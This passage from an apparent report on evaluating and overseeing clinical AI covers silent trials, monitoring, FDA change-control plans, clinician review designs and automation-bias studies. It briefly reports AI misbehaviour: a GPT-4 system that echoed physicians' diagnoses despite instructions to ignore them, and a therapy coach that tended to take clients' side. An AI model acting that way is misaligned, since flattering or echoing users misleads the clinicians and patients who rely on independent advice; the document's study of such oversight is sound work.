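At this gate, the committee needs evidence that the tool still works on live data, that the data arrive complete and on time, and that staff could handle the number of alerts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no formal guidance, so hospitals have to choose the length and pass mark themselves. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicts length of stay for six months and 1,052 admissions. The Toronto team's clinicians agreed that its model had to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys.

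A silent trial is much harder to arrange once staff depend on a tool. Wong and colleagues thought it would have been ideal to compare both versions of the sepsis model by running them silently side by side, but they could not because the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

### From a few clinicians to the whole hospital

A silent trial can't show what people will do with the output, so the next step is to let a small group of clinicians use the tool under close observation. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for studies of this stage, lists what researchers should report but doesn't set a pass mark. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy* recommends studying how easy the tool is to use, how often clinicians override it, how often it declines to answer, and whether it disrupts other work. Researchers should also look for automation bias, the tendency to follow an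 automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists what a team may have to supply before clinical use, including a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet for users. The committee may also require a protocol approved by a research ethics board, in keeping with the Belmont Report.

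An accurate tool can still fail at this stage if it produces too many alerts. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an alert budget before deployment, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift. Suppose a committee decided its nurses could check at most 25 alerts for each case of sepsis found within 12 hours. Based on the figures in the table, the second version of Epic's model would pass at Emory and MetroHealth and fail at Michigan and Oregon.

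Before a tool is used more widely, the committee and the clinical service that owns it should ask whether patients do better with it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that once a score triggers action, researchers have to evaluate the software and staff together, ideally by randomisation. High agreement between clinicians and the tool is weak evidence of benefit, since the clinicians may have stopped checking it. A hospital can introduce the tool ward by ward and compare the wards, as some prescribing systems are already introduced in phases. Hospitals often go ahead without such evidence. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. Wong and colleagues did not measure its effect on deaths, and wrote that this still needed to be studied.

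### Monitoring and withdrawal

After release, the tool's clinical owner should watch for signs of trouble that the committee specified in advance. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests watching for risk estimates that no longer match how often the event occurs, large differences between groups of patients, more false alarms, and missed cases that mattered. New equipment or a changed workflow should also prompt a new check, because the earlier tests may no longer apply.

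Even a good tool can appear to get worse. If an alert leads a doctor to treat early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may show a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may itself prompt those orders. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the second version went live, so this error is less likely in their study.

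*A testable framework* recommends that a hospital retune the tool, redesign the work around it or consider withdrawing it if alerts keep increasing and clinicians don't act on more of them. There is little evidence that hospitals do this, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice. According to Epic's own figures, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the company released a replacement. Some of these organisations may have tested the first version and found it adequate, since its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, though all four did better with the new version.

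### Changing a tool after approval

A hospital's test results apply only to the version of a tool it tested. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker installs a new version, so the tests are meaningful, but any fault also remains until then. When the FDA regulates the software as a device, a significant change would ordinarily require a new application, which discourages small improvements.

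A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem by letting the regulator review, in advance, the changes a maker may later make to an AI device without a new application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan along with the device's application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes will still need a new submission.

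Suppose the maker of a thyroid program like Koios DS has a plan to retrain the part that tells cysts from solid nodules, using scans from more brands of ultrasound machine. The plan requires the company to test each new version on 1,000 nodules never used for training. The new version must recommend biopsy for at least as many of the cancers as the approved version did, and for no more of the benign nodules. If it meets both conditions, the company can send it to hospitals without asking the FDA again. If it misses more cancers, the company can't release it under the plan, whatever else has improved. If the company also wants the program to assess lymph nodes, or to order the needle aspiration itself, it must apply to the FDA again, because the plan doesn't describe those changes.

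The company can therefore keep improving its product by trial and error on stored scans, but it can't change the pass mark after seeing the results. This is compatible with the rule against testing a tool on patients to find its faults.

*AEGIS*, a framework for supervising medical AI that changes after release, reports a test of such limits on successive updates of a sepsis model. Each update had to stay above an absolute minimum, and the researchers also compared it with a fixed reference. The framework then approved the update, approved it with conditions, referred it for clinical review or rejected it. The sixth update got only conditional approval because of differences between sites, and the seventh went to clinical review because it performed worse than the reference. The fixed reference guards against slow decline. If a maker compared each version only with the previous one and allowed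 a loss of one percentage point each time, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing.

An update that satisfies the FDA may still fail in a particular hospital. The 1,000 nodules might include none scanned on that hospital's machines, or the hospital's system might save images in a different format, as happened in Toronto. The hospital should therefore record which version it is running and repeat at least part of its local validation when the version changes.

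### Who runs these checks, and who can afford them

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI with their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated models after release. Fewer did so for all or most of their models (71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring). Two thirds said a dedicated committee or task force was among those responsible for evaluation.

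These figures probably make hospitals' testing look better than it is. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited responded, and the results don't show how thorough the evaluations were. Another 15% of the hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether they had evaluated any model for accuracy. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing.

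The figures also leave out generative AI, which has spread much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use was writing notes from recordings of visits. An AUROC can't show whether such a note is accurate, so hospitals need other tests for these tools.

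In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest US accreditor of healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on using AI responsibly. It calls for governance structures, privacy and data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It also recommends local validation, but lets each organisation adapt this to its circumstances. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. CHAI (2025) announced that more practical playbooks would follow, then a voluntary certification open to the Joint Commission's more than 22,000 accredited and certified organisations.

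Cohen and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, called the guidance a good start but objected to the burden on small hospitals. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that people at major hospital systems put the cost of properly vetting one complex new algorithm and its implementation at $300,000 to $500,000. Many hospitals can't pay that, and he thinks those that took the guidance seriously would have to decide whether to use AI at all. Patients in places with few specialists might then go without the tools that could help them most. Cohen also sees the guidance as a sign that the Joint Commission could make AI rules part of accreditation, which hospitals depend on for Medicare and Medicaid payments.

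The cost estimate is second-hand and applies to complex tools. Comparing a risk score with a hospital's own past records should cost much less, though it still takes an analyst, and a small hospital may not have one. Cohen would prefer more central testing and more sharing of results, so that hospitals don't each pay to learn the same thing. The Biden administration proposed private "assurance labs" to do this work in partnership with the government, but according to Cohen the Trump administration dislikes that approach and has not fully set out its own.

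The history of Epic's sepsis model suggests that some testing can be shared, while some must be done at each hospital. One shared test could have shown every customer that Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when doctors began treating it. But each hospital would still have had to find its own threshold, because the one that catches 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

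## How clinician review is built into the work

A hospital that has tested a tool and set its threshold still has to decide when the clinician sees the output and what happens when the clinician disagrees with it. The endocrinologist in the thyroid case might study the nodule before or after seeing the software's score. A second doctor might read the same scan, or the software might draft the whole report for the endocrinologist to sign at the end of the day. Researchers have tested several of these designs in randomised trials.

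### Who judges first

In one common design, the clinician examines the patient and records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, then keeps or revises that diagnosis. Another design shows the AI's answer at the start. This can save time, but it may anchor the clinician, pulling their judgement towards the AI's answer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In one group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised them if they wished. The other 27 gave the system the case first and used its analysis to write their answers.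 In both groups, the system could then set out where it and the physician agreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Before consulting the AI, the second group had scored 75% using ordinary references alone. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, because the trial had only enough physicians to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to a real decision, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference could be chance too.

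These results challenge the view that the clinician should always judge first, but the clinician-first design in this trial had a weakness that a hospital could avoid. The system received the physician's answers along with the case and tended to repeat them, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A second opinion that repeats the physician's own diagnoses tells the physician little. A hospital could instead give the software only the patient's data, store the output, and reveal it after the clinician has recorded a view. Everett and colleagues did not test that design.

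Recording the clinician's first answer also shows what the AI changed. After the AI's second opinion, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Neither order did better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%. This is weak evidence for leaving the physician out, because the written cases already included the history, examination and test results that a doctor would otherwise have to collect.

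### A check during the visit

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses the clinician-first order with real patients. Its clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the United States. While an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check them in the background at decision points in the visit. Green means the tool found no concern, yellow marks advice the officer may ignore, and red marks a concern the officer has to review. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), officers did not have to follow the advice and remained responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral.

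Michigan Public (2026) reported that an officer named Njeri heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited the tool and said that on any other day she would have missed the sign and the child would have gone home.

Penda's first evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. To get these results, Penda had to fit the tool into the officers' usual workflow and encourage them to use it.

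*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned officers to work with or without the tool and counted the patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. Experienced clinicians who did not know which officers had used AI rated the notes and treatment plans of those who had used it as better.

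Both findings may be right. Many primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, and the trial recorded only about 100 treatment failures in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The tool's warnings were also sometimes wrong. According to epocrates, experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. An officer has to recognise the exceptions during the visit.

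### Independent readings

In a stricter design, each reader assesses the case without seeing the other's answer, and disagreements go to a third reader or a meeting. Breast screening in Germany already works this way without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the difficult ones.

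AI can replace one of the two readers or join them as a third. Dembrower and colleagues tested AI as a third reader in the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises. The radiologists could not see the AI's results. Any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readings were superior to the usual two.

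Keeping the readers apart helps because their mistakes may then differ. Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool each miss 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, only about four cancers will be missed by both. If the radiologist simply follows the AI, both will miss the same 20. The true figure would probably be somewhere in between, since faint cancers are hard for both to see.

Independent reading also creates work. If two readers each flag 30 of 1,000 women's scans and agree on ten, the 40 scans flagged by only one reader need a third opinion, which a small clinic may have nobody to give.

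### Sorting cases before anyone reads them

Screening programmes that are short of radiologists are more interested in designs that reduce the number of readings. The largest test of such a design is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

In the study reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists knew the score and looked at the images unmarked, then looked again with suspicious spots marked if the score was 8 or higher. The riskiest 1% of examinations carried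 an extra flag, and the radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

At least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. When two radiologists read a scan, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, so the two readings were not independent.

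The trial also had a safety check, after 80,000 women had enrolled, to confirm that the new procedure was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, and the trial continued. The table combines the later results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

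| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the standard rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that interval was just under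 the 20% limit, so the new procedure passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

The two rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves most of the 76 extra cancers to be explained. Some were presumably tumours that the next screening round would have found. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have troubled the patient. The AI group had 68 cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, compared with 45 in the other group, and some of these cancers never spread. About half of that increase was high-grade disease, which is more worrying. One round of screening isn't enough to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

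MASAI tested the whole package, so a clinic that copied only the single reading, without the marks or the instruction about the top 1%, could not rely on the trial's results. The clinic also could not assume that jurors would regard one reading as highly as two. Sixteen radiologists did all the reading at one Swedish centre, using images from one manufacturer's mammography machines.

A software update can also change which women get a second reader, even if the clinic keeps the same rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on stored examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers seen by only one radiologist would fall from about 13% to under 7%. Both versions gave the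 top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

### Drafts that wait for approval

In another design, the AI writes a draft, and the patient receives nothing until a clinician edits and approves it. The draft waits in a queue, so the clinician can review it hours later, which makes the design attractive to busy clinics.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for patients with long-term illnesses. A language model drafts a report on whether the patient has taken the medication and done the home measurements, what this means and what to do next. The physician checks the draft on a single page, with a chart beside each passage, then picks a follow-up interval and approves the report. Three physicians tried the system on 24 reports. They changed only about 8% of the text and found no serious safety problems,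 but they did not report saving time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the physician's responsibility for every sentence, which means checking them all even if nearly all are right. The study was very small and measured time saved with a questionnaire, so its evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

Google's guardrailed AMIE conducts the patient interview as well as writing the draft. *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2025) describes how the system takes a patient's history by text chat but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and management plan, which a primary care physician reviews before making the decision. In a randomised test with 60 simulated cases, the developers compared the system with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians working under the same restriction.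 The system took better histories and proposed better plans, and the decisions after physician review were also better. The developers acknowledge that the test probably understated the clinicians' abilities, because clinicians don't normally work this way.

Reviewing AMIE's cases took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. This differs from Zhang's pilot, probably because AMIE replaces the conversation with the patient as well as the writing. But a physician who was not in the conversation can't easily tell what the patient would have said if asked a different question, even though they can read the transcript and check whether the plan fits the summary.

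The form of a draft can make it easier to review. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, tested a system that lists several treatment options, what doctors must establish before each can proceed, and what to do if the findings are unfavourable. In one case, a 68-year-old depended on continuous oxygen and had a suspected recurrence of cancer. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, provided that doctors confirmed the recurrence and established that the lungs could tolerate treatment, with palliative care as the fallback. A reviewer can see from such a draft which tests should come before a treatment that could irreversibly injure the lungs.

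In the test, 250 physicians wrote plans for lung cancer cases, and the researchers scored how fully each plan covered an expert panel's requirements. Plans averaged 53 points out of 100 without help, 61 with a reference search and 66 with the AI's strategy. The AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who had its help. Some physicians may have missed useful advice, but the score measures completeness, and a physician can leave something out for a good reason. No patient received treatment based on these plans.

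### Escalation, alerts and records

All these designs need rules for passing a case to a clinician, or from one clinician to another. The usual trigger is a high score, as in MASAI, but missing information can matter just as much. Zhang's system automatically marks a patient with high blood pressure as urgent if they have skipped the daily readings, even if everything else looks fine, because the gap may hide a problem. The rules also need to cover software failure. When Transpara could not process an examination in MASAI, the scan went back to the standard reading procedure. Without such a rule, a hospital may not assign these scans to anyone.

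Clinicians have more freedom to override some alerts than others. With Penda's red signal, the officer must look at the alert but doesn't have to follow it. A hard stop blocks the next step until someone with authority lifts it. Hard stops make sense before an irreversible act that can wait, such as removing a thyroid based on a disputed scan. For emergencies such as a stroke, the hospital would need someone who could lift the stop at any hour.

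Many systems require a reason when a clinician overrides them. The reasons help a hospital tell a faulty tool from an unusual patient. If several endocrinologists write that the software mistook a cyst for a solid nodule, the maker has an error to fix, but if one writes that the patient is too frail for surgery, the tool may be working correctly. Requiring a reason only for overrides makes agreeing quicker, which gives clinicians an incentive to agree. A hospital could reduce this incentive by also asking for a reason in a random share of the cases where the clinician accepts the recommendation.

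A log should record the software version, the data it received, its output, the clinician's answer before and after seeing that output, and the time between display and sign-off. An approval alone doesn't show how long the clinician spent on the case. Everett and colleagues kept full transcripts of their trial, which showed that six of the 70 physicians had not always followed the procedure and that in 10% of the AI-second cases the system had failed to display the required comparison of the two opinions.

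### What reviewing everything costs

If an AI system writes 200 drafts a day and one clinician must approve each of them, the review takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds per draft, or ten hours, more than a working day, at three minutes per draft. If one draft in 50 is wrong, the clinician has four to find, about one every 25 minutes at the faster pace or every two and a half hours at the slower one.

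Three minutes may not be enough to review a draft. Zhang and colleagues say that writing one of their reports by hand takes at least 15 minutes, and their physicians felt that reviewing a draft took about as long. At 15 minutes each, 200 drafts would take 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six physicians.

Making the AI more accurate does not shorten the review. If only one draft in 500 is wrong, a careful review still takes ten hours a day, but the clinician sees an error only once every two and a half days. Automation bias and loss of skill also become a concern during such long runs of correct drafts.

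An institution in this position can hire more reviewers, produce fewer drafts, or use the same hours to review only some outputs carefully instead of approving every one. If it does none of these, reviews will get shorter until sign-off is a formality.

### From approval to sampling

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, chose that option for an AI coach for clients to use between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe 352,649 conversations over about ten months. That is more than 1,100 a day, and at three minutes each, reading them all would take over 55 hours a day. The coach would also be of little use to clients if they had to wait for a clinician to approve every reply. Scult and colleagues argue that approving everything could make care less safe, because people are bad at staying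 alert for rare errors.

The company uses a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. During each conversation, a second language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger. If the concern is mild, the system asks whether the client is safe and offers resources. If a client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

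Another model scores every conversation afterwards, and clinicians review a selection. They start with conversations where the safety system intervened, and they sample low-scoring and unusually long ones more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find problems the automated scoring missed.

Through this review, clinicians noticed that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to how much earlier conversation the model could draw on, and reduced that amount. A clinician approving one message at a time might not have noticed either pattern.

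The evidence on missed problems is thinner. Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Suppose the clinician has 100 minutes for the 200 drafts and spends three on each, enough to read 33. A random 33 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the four errors. If the clinician instead read 33 drafts flagged by an automated scorer, and those were wrong four times as often as the rest, they would contain about 1.8. The clinician would see more of the errors in the same time, but most would still go out unread.

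Scult and colleagues do not report how many conversations clinicians read or how many dangerous ones the safety model missed. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. An outside check would therefore be useful, but it would need a large sample to find rare failures. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations contained a serious failure, a random sample of 300 would have about a 74% chance of containing none. Reviewers would need to read roughly 3,000 without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

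Reviewers who read a conversation afterwards also can't take back what the coach wrote. That may be acceptable for a coach with such narrow duties, whose clients have a therapist who can correct a bad suggestion at the next session. It would be much harder to accept for software that orders biopsies, because the first error a reviewer found might already have led to an operation.

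## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Requiring a clinician's approval protects a patient from a wrong AI recommendation only if the clinician notices the error. To measure how often clinicians notice, researchers give them AI advice that contains known errors and count how many they miss. The researchers are mainly looking for automation bias.

### Trials with planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this kind with ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary references and ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians saw GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the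 researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so the loss in those three was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

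The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Physicians also miss errors in more routine work. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average, each physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. When surveyed, 90% agreed that the drafts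 were trustworthy.

Researchers had found the same tendency before clinicians began using language models. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

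| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy with a good tool might not notice which radiologists could work without it.

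### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors a program makes by itself. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that CORA made by itself. CORA is a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its citations, judged whether the citations supported that choice, and could change their own answer.

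The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. The citations seem to have made a large difference. Physicians who thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, but those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's.

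In a larger, randomised test, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

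When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses still adopted it in 63% of cases if the justification was sound and 80% if it was not. For those who saw a single diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases. In this trial, the radiologists who saw a list followed wrong advice most often, even though doctors use such lists to avoid accepting the first answer too readily.

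Pathologists in another randomised trial resisted the AI's errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that in 12 of those (10%) a pathologist went wrong by adopting its error. The pathologists may have got some of the others wrong for other reasons.

Such differences may depend partly on how easily the clinician can check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A pathologist can look at the slide again, but a physician checking a plausible explanation of a rare rash may have only a citation chosen by the same program to compare it with.

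### Remedies

Training alone did not ensure that physicians caught the AI's errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where every participant had taken the 20-hour course. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Explanations of the AI's advice have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats brought no significant gain. Part of the advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when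 it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But this also removed the cases in which better advice could have helped most.

Explanations also affect experts and novices differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a fluent explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

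Physicians in Xu's study deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did at least as well as those who saw it second. The two results are compatible if seeing the answer first makes physicians more deferential, because Everett's AI was usually right and deferring to it usually helped. A hospital that wants its clinicians to catch the AI's remaining errors has more reason to make them form their own view first.

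The most direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by some of the same researchers as the Pakistani trial. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Three language models from different families supplied these ratings. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

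The gain is encouraging, but the warning came from other AI systems, which may detect an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three models made the same mistake as the adviser, the light would be green and the physician would have even less reason to look closely. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found some support for using a mixture of systems. When one language model reviewed another's medical advice, combinations of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

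### The break-even catch rate

Reviewers sometimes reject correct AI outputs, so whether review reduces total errors depends on the reviewers' mistakes as well as the AI's.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors leaves 20. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 28.5 errors on average, for a total of 48.5, which is only 1.5 fewer than with no review. A reviewer who catches only 30% of the AI's errors leaves 35 and adds the same 28.5, for a total of 63.5, so patients would be better off without the review.

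Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer's catch rate is above

c* = f(1 − e) / e

In this example, the break-even rate is 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 57%. The formula holds only if a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with a right one. If some of the replacements are also wrong, the reviewer has to catch more errors to break even. The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the AI's accuracy when the reviewer still overrides 3% of correct outputs.

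| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 20 | Unattainable |

In the last row, catching every error would remove only 20, while the wrong overrides would add about 29. As an AI tool improves, its reviewers must therefore become more selective about overriding it. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors, like the average physician in Biro's test, would reduce the 50-error tool's total errors only if they overrode fewer than about 1.8% of its correct outputs.

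The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study allow the same calculation for real physicians. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and right in 644. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 (a catch rate of 34%) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 (about 10%). With CORA's help they made 128 errors, far fewer than the 215 they made unaided but more than CORA's 92. To break even with CORA alone, they would have needed a catch rate of 73%.

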